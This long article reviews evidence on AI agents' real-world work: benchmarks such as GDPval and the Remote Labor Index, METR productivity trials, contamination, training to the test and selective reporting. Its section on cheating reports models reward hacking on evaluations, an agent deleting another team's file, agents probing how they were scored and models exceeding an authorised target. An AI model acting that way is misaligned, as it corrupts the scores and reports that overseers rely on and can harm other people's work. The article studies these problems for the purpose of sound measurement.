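A GDPval win rate also doesn't distinguish between losses where the AI's work was slightly worse and losses where it was disastrous. Justified Posteriors reports that 2.7% of the AI's losses involved a catastrophic error, such as insulting a customer or recommending fraud. An employer might tolerate many slightly worse spreadsheets but not a single error of that kind.

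Neither benchmark covers a whole job. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, expect progress on both to correlate with real usefulness, but point out that the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained. Even a score of 100% would not show that AI could replace a designer who spends half the week finding out what clients want.

### The latest scores, and why people still do the judging

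By mid-2026 the best result on the Remote Labor Index had risen to 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* (The Decoder gives 16.1%). Claude Fable 5 achieved this score, ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 at 8.3% and GPT-5.5 at 6.3%. The best agent's total rose from 6 out of 240 projects to 38, far too large an increase to be chance.

Some of the increase came from a better scaffold. The new agents had up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional programs and a second AI agent that criticised each draft until it accepted one or the budget ran out. The results therefore don't isolate the improvement in the models, but they show what the models could deliver with a good scaffold, which is arguably what clients care about.

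Later GDPval scores are harder to compare with the 47%. The research firm Artificial Analysis runs its own version, the *GDPval-AA Leaderboard*, which ranks models through blind comparisons between pairs of outputs. The results are given as Elo ratings, the system used in chess. Claude Opus 4.8 led in June 2026 with a rating of 1890. Under the usual chess formula, a model rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of their comparisons. The rating therefore measures how a model does against other models, not how often an expert would prefer its work to a professional's.

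To make this grading much cheaper, the Center for AI Safety built an AI judge for the Remote Labor Index. The judge opened the AI's and the professional's files and decided whether a client would accept the AI's work. The center adjusted the judge's threshold until it matched the human verdicts on four earlier models, which had a combined success rate of 3.3%. On two new models, the judge passed more projects than people had, 17.9% against 6.25% for GPT-5.5 and 18.8% against 8.33% for Opus 4.8.

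For a bathroom redesign, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of the new room, but it had made the picture with an image generator. The 3D model was misshapen and had no surface textures. A human evaluator who opened the 3D file would see these flaws immediately, but an AI judge that has trouble with the software might look only at the picture. In Epoch's November round, Hong also found that models ranked their own output above better human work.

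The AI judge still ranked the models almost correctly, with a rank correlation of 0.90. Evaluators could use it, as they use ordinary benchmark scores, to see which of two agents is better, but not to determine how many projects a business could safely hand over to an agent.

### Whether one employer's standards say much about others

Epoch, a small research group with particular tastes, chose the tasks and set the standard. Another employer might be happy with a cluttered graph. Eleven tasks is also a very small sample. If each model's scores had a standard deviation of 20 points across tasks, its average over 11 tasks would have a standard error of about 6 points. If the two models' results were also independent, the 17-point difference between Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra would be only about twice its standard error.

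Other evaluators rank the models differently. GDPx is a benchmark of 206 tasks from 14 specialised data suppliers, in fields such as chip design, law and biology. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) rank GPT-6.2 Astra first, although they consider it bad at software engineering. They chose the fields where they think the most advanced models will matter most, and they criticise GDPval for choosing occupations by their share of the economy. A company choosing a model should probably try the models on its own work before relying on either Epoch's ranking or theirs.

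The share of acceptable work varies even more. AI CERTs, a certification company, describes an MIT study with more than 17,000 human evaluations of AI output on text tasks. Evaluators judged that a manager could use about 50% of the output without edits in mid-2024 and nearly 65% a year later. Shortly after that, the best agent scored 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index. No single percentage describes how much "real work" AI can do, because the share depends on the task and on how good the result needs to be.

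No model passed any of the 11 tasks in Epoch's October round, but even if those tasks were a random sample of Epoch's work, that result would be compatible with models being able to do up to about 24% of such work. The sample was not quite random, because Epoch removed the chart task once a model could do it. If Epoch keeps removing tasks for this reason, models will always seem to fail everything, however much of the work they have taken over. A running count of the tasks Epoch has handed over to models would be more informative.

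The freelance marketplace Upwork tested agents on 322 jobs that real clients had posted and human freelancers had already completed. People Managing People's *What Your Agents Can’t Finish Without You* explains that expert freelancers wrote between 5 and 20 criteria for each job and marked them as critical, important, optional or pitfalls. A job counted as complete only if the work met every critical criterion. This rule avoids a weakness of simple percentage scores, where a fatal error can lower the score no more than a minor one.

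The objection is weaker against the comparisons in which people and programs judged the same output. If METR's maintainers had unusual tastes, they should have rejected the human code used as a control for the same reasons. They did reject almost a third of it, but the gap remained after METR adjusted for that. The gap also appeared in all three projects, at about 18 points for scikit-learn and 23 for Sphinx. On the Remote Labor Index, which covers a different kind of work, the AI judge's verdicts were two to three times too generous.

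Such a control would also make Epoch's scores easier to interpret. If new employees typically met 95% of the requirements on a first attempt, a model at 65% would be far behind them. If they typically met 75% and reached 100% only after a colleague's comments, much of the model's shortfall might come from having no chance to revise.

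## What AI agents achieve in actual workplaces

Even when an AI agent's work is acceptable, it may not save time, because someone has to explain the task and check the result and might have finished sooner alone. To measure how AI affects a worker's output, researchers have to compare similar work done with and without it.

### METR's randomised trial of 2025

METR made this comparison with 16 experienced open-source programmers in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). The programmers listed 246 real issues from their own projects and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. METR then used a simulated coin flip to decide whether they could use AI on each issue. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code, and the programmers had worked on them for five years on average. When AI was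 allowed, most used Cursor Pro, a code editor with built-in AI, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

Tasks took the programmers 19% longer with AI. They had expected it to cut their working time by 24%, and after the study they thought it had cut it by 20%. A task that would have taken two hours without AI therefore took about 2 hours 23 minutes, while the programmers believed it had taken about 1 hour 36 minutes. Among outside experts, economists had predicted a 39% reduction and machine-learning specialists 38%.

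The programmers didn't notice the slowdown, even though the evidence for it came from working times they recorded themselves. They could ignore the AI whenever they thought it wouldn't help, so they must often have misjudged when to use it. Becker and colleagues list this over-optimism as one of five likely causes of the slowdown, along with the programmers' familiarity with their projects, the size of those projects, the AI's unreliability and its lack of unwritten project knowledge. The programmers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output.

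The 95% confidence interval ran from 2% to 39% longer, so the slowdown could have been very small. Becker and colleagues also warn against applying the result to small new projects or unfamiliar code, where AI might have helped a great deal. The trial tested the tools of early 2025, so its percentage is weak evidence about today's agents. The gap between what the programmers believed and what happened is still a good reason to be wary of people's own estimates.

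### Why the experiment became unreliable

METR started a second experiment with newer tools in August 2025. In February, METR (2026) reported data on more than 800 tasks from 57 programmers, 10 of whom had taken part in the first trial. AI reduced completion time by an estimated 18% for those 10 (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% for the 47 newcomers (interval from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, so neither result alone shows that AI helped.

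By then many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One programmer avoided issues that AI could finish in 2 hours but would take a person 20 hours. METR had also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made recruitment harder.

An experiment can understate how much time AI saves if programmers leave out the tasks where it helps most. Suppose a programmer has nine tasks that each take 2 hours by hand and 1.8 hours with AI, plus one that takes 20 hours by hand and 2 hours with AI. AI cuts the total from 38 hours to about 18, a saving of 52%. If the programmer leaves the long task out of the experiment, the measured saving is only 10%.

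It had also become harder for programmers to say how long a task had taken them, because they often started an agent on it and worked on something else while it ran. Some also failed to finish tasks on which they weren't allowed to use AI, and one finished none of theirs. METR concluded that AI probably did speed up these programmers and that its estimates of the speedup were likely too low, but that the data were very weak evidence about the size of the effect.

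*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), a blogger's reanalysis of the data, estimates a 6% speed-up overall and 12% on tasks where the programmers had expected AI to save a lot of time. The estimate for the programmer who gained most is 25%. These differences are modest, but the reanalysis can't account for tasks that people never submitted.

### Surveys and fixed tasks

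METR then tried methods that don't require anyone to give up AI. Between February and April 2026, it surveyed 349 technical workers (METR, 2026), asking separately about speed (how long the same tasks would have taken without AI) and value (how much more useful their work had become). The median answer was 3x for speed but only 1.4x to 2x for value, depending on the wording.

AI can speed up tasks by much more than it increases the value of people's work, because it changes which tasks they choose to do. A researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week. But without AI, the researcher would sensibly have skipped the dashboard, and having it may barely improve the project.

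The survey answers are probably too high. Respondents put their gain in March 2025 at about 1.3 times, although METR's trial measured a slowdown that same spring. The two groups did different work, so both results could be right, but the trial's participants had also believed that AI was helping. METR examined seven people who gave at least two answers of 10 times or more. It could see public work from two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains of any group.

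METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, a pilot experiment published on 30 November 2026, gave every participant eight hours of working time to make the same fine-tuning script run faster. Fine-tuning means giving an existing model further training. METR randomly assigned participants to work with Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. People using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people using Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

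This design avoids two of the earlier problems, since everyone gets to use AI and nobody can hold back a task. But it measures only the difference between two models. If Opus 4.6 already made people faster at this task, the total benefit of Fable 5 would be larger than 1.8 times, and if Opus 4.6 slowed them down, it would be smaller. The task also has an unusually clear goal, because anyone can time a script. The result may not carry over to work where people must decide what is worth doing.

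### The tasks that OpenAI's researchers delegate

AI companies can observe agents in daily use without running an experiment. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers the company's own research staff. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the estimated share of tasks that agents completed without human intervention rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours.

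OpenAI described an earlier version of its method in September, in another *Research acceleration* post (2026). The tasks were whatever researchers asked their coding agents to do, and "researcher" meant anyone in the research organisation, including managers and people who build infrastructure. An AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded. The human completion times were estimates, whereas METR times people on most of its test tasks. OpenAI changed the method before November, so some of these details may no longer apply.

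In September, OpenAI excluded tasks with uncertain outcomes from its success rate. If 40 tasks out of 100 clearly succeed, 40 fail and 20 are uncertain, the published rate is 50%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 60%. Over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the September data involved at least one human intervention, so a rate that counts only unaided successes would leave out many tasks on which an agent was useful.

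Success also depended heavily on the type of work. Between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded unaided at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but at only 25% of those that involved writing code for running and serving models. The overall success rate can therefore change a good deal with the mix of tasks, even if the agents don't improve. If a fifth of the tasks were monitoring and the rest involved writing serving code, the overall rate would be about 36%. If monitoring grew to two fifths, the rate would rise to about 47%.

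The researchers chose which tasks to delegate, which can bias the figures in either direction. People tend to give an agent work they expect it to do well, so the success rate is probably higher than it would be on a random sample of their work. In Epoch's tests, where the evaluators chose the tasks, Hong found that no model met the employee standard on any task, although the standards also differed. The success rate rises as researchers learn which tasks agents do well, but researchers may also delegate harder tasks as agents improve, which lowers it. In September, OpenAI reported that researchers were delegating more high-level and longer tasks.

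OpenAI cautions that the change since March does not measure improvement in the agents alone. Better delegation alone seems unlikely to have doubled the rate for shorter tasks and nearly tripled it for longer ones, but we can't tell from these data how much of the increase it explains. OpenAI could find out by giving agents a random sample of its researchers' tasks every few months, including tasks the researchers would normally do themselves.

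Anthropic has published a similar-sounding figure that measures something else. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that Claude "led" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Leading means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. The figure weights tasks by human working time and relies partly on Claude's own ratings, so we can't use it to judge whether Anthropic's agents are better or worse than OpenAI's.

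### When delegating a task saves time

An agent that succeeds 46% of the time might save its user hours or waste them, depending on how long it takes to delegate the task and check the result. Suppose a task takes a person four hours, and delegating and checking take half an hour. The agent succeeds with probability p. If it fails, the person does the whole task by hand. The expected time in hours is

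0.5 + (1 − p) × 4

This is less than four hours only if p is greater than 0.5/4, or 12.5%. If delegating and checking take two hours, p has to be greater than 50%. In general, the agent's success rate has to exceed the time spent delegating and checking divided by the time the task takes by hand.

| Time to delegate and check | Success rate needed to break even | Expected time if the agent succeeds 46% of the time |
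|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 12.5% | 2 hours 40 minutes |
| 1 hour | 25% | 3 hours 10 minutes |
| 2 hours | 50% | 4 hours 10 minutes |
| 3 hours | 75% | 5 hours 10 minutes |

The same improvement in an agent can therefore matter a lot to one worker and very little to another. If delegating a task and checking the result takes an hour, an agent with a 23% success rate wastes about five minutes per task, and one with a 46% success rate saves about 50 minutes. If that work takes three hours, both agents waste time. Monitoring a training run is a good task to delegate partly because someone can often confirm a reported problem quickly. But a reviewer of serving code may have to understand all of it before trusting it.

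The calculation underestimates the time saved if a failed attempt is still useful, like the code in METR's small 2025 experiment that a person could have made ready to merge in an estimated 26 minutes. But mistakes that people miss would reduce the saving. If one task in 20 contains an unnoticed error that later takes 20 hours to fix, the average task takes an hour longer. With half an hour for delegating and checking and a 46% success rate, the expected saving would fall from 80 minutes to 20.

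The formula leaves out the time an agent spends working, because the person can do something else in the meantime. The Rundown AI reports that more than two thirds of OpenAI's researchers averaged daily peaks of at least four agents running at once. Checking is harder to do in parallel. If each agent's work took two hours to check, checking the work of four agents would fill an eight-hour day.

### Why economic effects lag behind scores

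Hong and colleagues note that AI keeps overtaking people on new benchmarks while its economic impact seems to grow more slowly. Four common explanations are weak benchmarks, slow adoption, the effort of checking AI output, and bottlenecks elsewhere in a job. All four probably contribute.

Weak benchmarks make AI look more useful than it is. Hong and colleagues point out that designers often calibrate benchmarks to show progress over earlier AI, not to compare AI with people. Productivity experiments can also overstate AI's usefulness. Becker and colleagues cite one in which AI assistance made programmers 56% faster at writing a very basic web server, with automatic tests they could see. In their own trial, which used real issues in large projects, AI slowed programmers down. The two studies also used different tools and programmers, so the tasks may not explain the whole difference. Naam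 finds that agents inside OpenAI and Google handle far shorter tasks than METR's trend would suggest.

Slow adoption matters more outside the AI companies. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, a study of OpenAI's Codex agent by Johnston, Holtz and other company staff and outside economists, found that the number of active users grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026. Use was nearly universal within OpenAI but lower and more uneven elsewhere. A firm that has barely started using agents can't gain much from them, however well they score on benchmarks. But slow adoption can't explain why agents inside OpenAI still failed to finish more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks unaided.

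Inside such a company, the effort of checking agents' work is a better explanation. Researchers interviewed by OpenAI complained about "AI slop" and agents' poor research judgment, according to The Rundown AI. It also reports that OpenAI released a large set of mathematical results on 6 October and withdrew three manuscripts the next day, because a sign error had undermined one argument and the work that depended on it. The company revised 14 others. Mathematics is an unusually favourable case, because a computer can check a proof once someone has written it in a formal language, while most offices have no such way to check a business plan.

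The need to check agents' work also helps explain why the economic effects could arrive unevenly. Workers gain nothing from a better agent until its success rate passes their break-even point, and then they may start delegating a whole category of work. This happened at Epoch with basic chart-making, which it now partly automates.

Even perfectly reliable agents would speed up only the parts of a job they can do. Suppose a researcher spends 20 hours a week writing code and 20 hours choosing experiments and interpreting results. If an agent makes the coding eight times as fast, the same work takes 22.5 hours instead of 40, so the researcher is about 1.8 times as productive. Even if the coding took no time, the researcher would be only twice as productive.

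According to Anthropic's figures, its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. METR's Thomas Kwa (2026) used standard economic models to estimate the effect on research, and concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output. That gain can exceed the limit in the simple example because people can switch to projects that need more code. But Kwa assumes that each line of code is as good and as concise as before. If agents write twice as many lines to do the same thing, eight times as much code is only four times as much useful work. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's conclusion.

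Instead of counting lines of code, Epoch AI asked three AI models to estimate how long an experienced engineer would need, without AI, to reproduce individual changes merged into OpenAI's public Codex repository. On a small but growing share of days, a single contributor produced more than 24 hours' worth of work. This suggests large gains for some engineers on some days, although the estimates come from AI models and don't cover the rest of the engineers' jobs.

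OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of its researchers' time and become the main bottlenecks. In its September data, high-level planning made up a tiny share of what agents wrote. Computing power is another limit, since faster coding doesn't help a researcher who is waiting for chips to run an experiment. But agents can also remove bottlenecks. Several OpenAI teams that held office hours to help researchers with failed experiments saw attendance fall in 2026, and one stopped holding them.

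The most direct evidence that these gains add up for a whole organisation comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to The Rundown AI, METR's main estimate was that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), and AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration. If that is right, bottlenecks and the effort of checking agents' work have not cancelled out the benefit of agents at Anthropic. However, the assessment was not a controlled experiment, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The estimate also relies on benchmarks to measure the company's output, so it could overstate how much faster the models are improving at messier work.

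## Leaked answers, training to the test, cheating and selective reporting

Even if a benchmark's tasks closely matched real work, its scores could be too high. A model may have been trained on the answers or on very similar tasks, or it may have cheated. Its developer can also choose which results to publish and which scaffold to run the model in.

### Contamination

Much of the text that language models learn from comes from the internet, where people post benchmark questions and discuss the solutions. If a benchmark's questions or answers end up in a model's training data, which is called contamination, the model can recall an answer instead of working it out. OpenAI gave contamination as one of its reasons for abandoning SWE-bench Verified.

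Developers usually search their training data for exact copies of benchmark questions. OpenAI looked for shared runs of 13 words when it trained GPT-3, and for shared strings of 50 characters when it trained GPT-4. But *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) points out that paraphrases, fragments of solutions and discussions can remain after a developer has removed the original questions.

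One item in MBPP, a benchmark of basic Python problems, is to write a function that turns a list of lists into one simple list. The training data of the language model Olmo 3 contain another program that does the same job, with different instructions and variable names. A search for matching text would probably miss that program, but a model that learned from it could solve the item.

In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) measured how common such "semantic duplicates" are in the training data of Olmo 3. They chose this model because its developers publish that data. A program converted each text into a list of numbers, giving similar texts similar numbers, and used these to find the closest matches to each benchmark item. A language model then judged whether learning from a match would be enough to solve the item.

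Every MBPP problem had at least one semantic duplicate, and so did 76% of the problems from the programming competition site Codeforces. At least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, was in the training data word for word, a mistake that the Olmo team has since fixed. Spiesberger and colleagues also tested the filters that AI companies have described, and no single filter removed more than 6.5% of the semantic duplicates.

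The 76% is less certain than the 100%. In a human check, the AI judge wrongly accepted up to 5.5% of the non-duplicates. It looked at 100 matches per item in each of five datasets, so it had many chances to make a mistake. A second AI judge rechecked the accepted pairs, which should have removed many of the errors. But the search covered only 1% of the text from the first and largest stage of training, so it must have missed some duplicates.

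To measure how much semantic duplicates raise scores, the researchers trained Olmo 3 on reworded versions of half the items in MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning puzzles told as stories. Accuracy rose from 66% to about 86%, and it rose just as much on the half left out of training. The model's score on a different set of detective puzzles did not improve, but it was close to random guessing from the start, so those puzzles may have been too hard to show any improvement.

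In a more realistic experiment, each of the practised items had four semantic duplicates among 10,000 training examples, about the rate the researchers had estimated for MBPP in Olmo 3's data. Three models scored 10 to 11 points higher on the unpractised items than the same models trained on clean data. This doesn't show how inflated published scores are, because the models went through the examples ten times, and halfway through, Olmo showed no benefit on the unpractised items. The effect also varies by benchmark. Reworded ZebraLogic puzzles barely helped, and one version made the model worse.

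These experiments suggest that private test sets help only partly. The model had seen no version of the items in the unpractised half of MuSR, so that half was in effect a private test set, but the model's score on it still rose. A benchmark with some public examples and a private set written in the same way would have the same weakness.

Testing can also leak information. *BAITBENCH* (2026) describes how repeated use of the same hidden test can contaminate an evaluation. For instance, a developer might try ten ways of training a model, keep the one that scores best on the hidden test, try ten variations of that one, and repeat. This gradually fits the model to that test, even though the developer never reads a question.

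Another way to detect contamination is to write a new test of the same kind and see whether scores fall. In 2024 researchers at Scale AI did this for GSM8K, the set of school maths problems, by writing GSM1k, a set of about a thousand similar ones. Some models did noticeably worse on the new problems. The best models of the time did about as well on both sets, so contamination evidently doesn't explain everything they could do.

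A recent example shows a much larger drop. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity benchmark based on known software vulnerabilities, but noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a company blog post, reports that it scored only 39% on a version rebuilt without historical vulnerabilities. According to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, OpenAI warns that the model's earlier exposure to the known vulnerabilities may have inflated the 100% score.

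The new items may also be harder, so contamination may not account for the whole 61-point drop. Researchers could check the difficulty by giving both versions to skilled people, or to a model trained before the old vulnerabilities became public. If those test-takers score equally well on both, contamination becomes a much better explanation.

Rewording the original questions keeps their difficulty more or less the same, but the results can still mislead. A model that answers the original correctly and fails the paraphrase may have memorised the answer, or it may just be sensitive to wording. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) found many cases where a model failed the original but answered a paraphrase correctly. If a model loses 12 correct answers out of 100 when someone rewords the questions, but gains 10 others, the gains suggest that it is mostly just sensitive to wording, even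 though the losses alone would look like strong evidence of memorisation.

### Training to the test

A developer can raise a score even if no answers have leaked, by building training tasks that resemble the benchmark. If the benchmark consists of bugs in open-source Python projects, the developer can train the model on thousands of bugs from other projects. The model will probably get better at fixing bugs. It will also learn how the bug reports are written and what kinds of changes the tests accept, which is less useful to someone with a different kind of bug.

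Overlap checks can't rule out training to the test. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compared its 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 items from 12 groups of benchmarks, including three versions of Terminal-Bench, looking for exact matches, near-duplicates and similar meanings. That is a fairly thorough search for copied items. But if a model trained on such tasks improves on Terminal-Bench, a clean result would not show whether it has become better at command-line work in general or only at the kind of command-line task that benchmark designers tend to write.

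Training to the test is easier to detect when the same people design the training tasks and the test. *GDPevo* (2026) measures whether agents learn from experience of business tasks, using 24 groups of five training tasks and five test tasks. An agent could improve by reusing a template if the training tasks demonstrated the test procedure, but if they had nothing in common with the test, failing to improve would not show that the agent couldn't learn. *GDPevo* therefore spreads the rules over several training tasks and combines them differently in the test. For example, an agent might learn from one task that large refunds need a manager's approval and from another that wholesale customers have longer to return goods. The test might then involve a wholesale customer who wants a large refund.

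Outsiders can't arrange this for commercial models, because they neither control nor see the training data. They can, however, look at a second benchmark of the same ability. Spiesberger and colleagues recommend that developers always report one, since improvement on only the target benchmark suggests that the learning was shallow.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of training on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people enter a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Increasing the share of Arena data in a model's fine-tuning from zero to 70% raised its win rate on ArenaHard, a test made from Arena prompts, from 23.5% to 49.9%. The benefits for other tasks were limited. Few developers would use so much data from a single website, so the usual effect is probably smaller.

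Results on a second benchmark aren't always so clear. When Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on reworded MBPP problems, its score rose by about 7 points on the MBPP problems it hadn't practised and by 12 points, from 55% to 67%, on HumanEval, another set of Python problems. The model seems to have learned something about programming, even from near-copies of test items.

Spiesberger and colleagues discuss the view that developers should train models on every common task, so that the models rarely face anything unfamiliar. This seems reasonable for a common job, as long as the training covers the customer's tasks. An online shop would be happy to hire an engineer who had moved a thousand customer databases, even if the engineer could do nothing else. But if developers choose training tasks to resemble a benchmark, they may leave out many of the tasks their customers need.

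Training to the test also distorts rankings if one developer does more of it than another. Researchers with access to the models could reduce this distortion by giving each model the same practice tasks before testing it. A model already trained on such tasks should gain less from the practice than the others.

### Cheating

Some models cheat, or "reward hack", by exploiting the scoring rule to get a high score instead of doing the task. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also counts it as cheating when a model breaks the rules of the evaluation or goes outside the permitted scope. Reinforcement learning can encourage such behaviour because it rewards whatever passes the check.

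In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan published cheating rates for 20 models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. Each rate is the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8%. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 were both at 4.1%, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon was at 8.0%. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest rate, 62.8%, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026).

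The order of the best few models is uncertain. The confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, but the difference between these models and Gemini 3.8 Flash is far too large to be chance. Gray Swan sells private evaluations to AI developers, which is a possible conflict of interest, although Faisal reports that the company pays for the public tests itself and has a written policy on such conflicts.

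Gray Swan's rates come from scenarios it wrote to study cheating, so they don't show how much cheating inflates ordinary benchmark scores. Some of the behaviour also would not raise a score elsewhere. In one case, an agent that was supposed to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was still using.

*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) directly measured how much cheating inflated scores on one set of cybersecurity tasks. The security company Dreadnode ran 22 models on 23 tasks and audited every attempt. The models passed 41.5% of attempts but cheated in 37.1% of those passes, so they passed honestly in 26.1% of attempts. Their true success rate probably lies between 26.1% and 41.5%, because a model that cheated on a task might have been able to solve it honestly.

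With the strictest instructions not to cheat, the rate of cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5%, but eight models still passed at least one task by cheating.

Earlier audits had found much less cheating. Kouremetis cites a review by NIST, the US government's standards institute, that found it in 0.3% of the logs for a similar benchmark. That figure includes failed attempts, whereas Dreadnode's 37.1% counts only passes, but this can't explain a difference of more than a hundredfold. Differences in the models, the opportunities to cheat that the test software gave them and the auditors' methods probably all contributed. The *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, which covers 13 models on other kinds of task, found rates from 0% to 13.9%. Because the rates vary so much, correcting a published score for cheating requires reading the transcripts rather than subtracting a standard allowance.

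In practice the reader is usually another AI model. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared AI judges with other ways of catching agents that cheat on programming problems. The judges were very good at recognising clear cases, and extra hidden tests added little. Ambiguous cases are harder. AISI therefore treats its figures as lower bounds, and NIST had people confirm each case its software found, which removes false alarms but can't recover cases the software missed.

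Some of OpenAI's agents also tried to find out how they were being scored during a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026. This makes a low cheating rate harder to interpret, because a model that knows what evaluators look for might behave better in a test than elsewhere. OpenAI later built an evaluation based on that incident. It reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, went beyond the authorised target in 48% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none. But OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that seeing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings. AISI also expects more capable models to cheat in ways that are harder to detect, according to The Decoder.

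### Selective reporting

Selective reporting can make a published score too high even if every test was fair and the model didn't cheat. Suppose a developer has ten versions of a model, all equally good, and each would get 80% on an endless supply of items. On a benchmark with 400 items, the standard error is 2 points, so some versions will score around 78% and others around 82%. If the developer publishes only the best score, it will be too high by about 1.54 standard errors on average, or about 3 points.

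| Versions tested | Average excess of the best score, in standard errors | Excess in points if the standard error is 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 2.3 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 3.1 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 4.0 |

The figures in the table are calculated as if the versions' errors were independent, but versions of one model tend to get the same items wrong. With a correlation of 0.5 between their errors, the excess for ten versions falls from 3.1 points to about 2.2.

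If some versions are better than others, choosing the one with the highest score makes sense, and only part of its lead is luck. If the versions' true abilities also have a standard deviation of 2 points, the highest-scoring of ten will score about 4.4 points above the average version, and about half of that lead will be real. Testing the chosen version again on new items would remove the half that came from luck.

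Singh and colleagues found that Chatbot Arena had let a few companies test many versions of their models privately and publish only the score of the one they preferred. Meta tested 27 private versions shortly before it released Llama 4 in 2025, while no academic laboratory tested any during the period the researchers monitored.

To see how much luck affected the ratings, the researchers submitted the same model twice without telling the Arena's organisers. One copy was rated 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models ranked between them. The margins of error were about plus or minus 20 points, so chance could easily explain the 17-point gap. If these were 95% intervals, the standard error was about 11 points, and the highest rating among ten identical models would be about 17 points too high on average. The researchers also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which were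 rated 1059 and 1097. Some of that gap may reflect a real difference in how much people liked the answers.

We don't know how much Meta or anyone else gained, because Singh and colleagues could see that the private versions existed but not their final scores. Their simulations don't settle the question either, because the paper's summary of them gives a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 versions, while the main text gives about 50 points from testing 20. Several of the researchers acknowledge that they worked at Cohere, which competes on the Arena. These are reasons to doubt the exact numbers, but the basic argument only requires that scores are noisy and that companies can hide the lower ones. Singh and colleagues recommend that the Arena publish every score, including those of private versions.

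Selective reporting is more misleading when the public can't use the version of a model that got the score. In 2025 critics accused Meta of publishing Llama 4 results from an internal version, and Yann LeCun later said the company had fudged the results, according to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

Companies can also rerun an evaluation under different conditions until the score improves. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, two Stanford researchers, call this "benchmaxxing". Their criticism followed the launch of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Fortune (2026) found that OpenAI had changed several scores in its announcement after publishing it. A score for Anthropic's competing model Fable 5.1 fell from 87.8% to 78% within three hours and later rose to 83%. TNW adds that Astra's hallucination rate went from 4.2% to 2% and back.

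These changes don't prove that OpenAI was choosing flattering numbers. Some favoured Anthropic, and OpenAI said it always verifies its results before publication and that most evaluations vary by a few points. Vincent Sunn Chen of the data company Snorkel AI told Fortune that scores routinely change in the last hours before a launch, and suggested that companies explain any revision. Without an explanation, readers can't tell whether a company corrected a mistake or reran the test in the hope of a better score.

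### GPT-6 Astra and the ARC-AGI-3 adapter

A dispute about Astra's most famous score, on ARC-AGI-3, shows that the scaffold can affect a score far more than a lucky run can. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. A model has to work out the rules and the goal by playing, and its score depends on how few actions it needs compared with people.

OpenAI had already complained about the benchmark's standard scaffold in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The scaffold threw away the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time from a record of its moves and some brief notes. When the record became too long, the scaffold dropped the oldest part. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and used "compaction" to summarise a long history instead of cutting it, GPT-5.6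 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

ARC Prize, the foundation behind the benchmark, then tested GPT-6 Astra both ways on games that are not public. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these results:

| Scaffold | Astra's best score | Cost of that run | Score with reasoning turned off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62.7% | $26,098 | 35.2% |
| With OpenAI's adapter | 99.9% | $18,817 | 96.7% |

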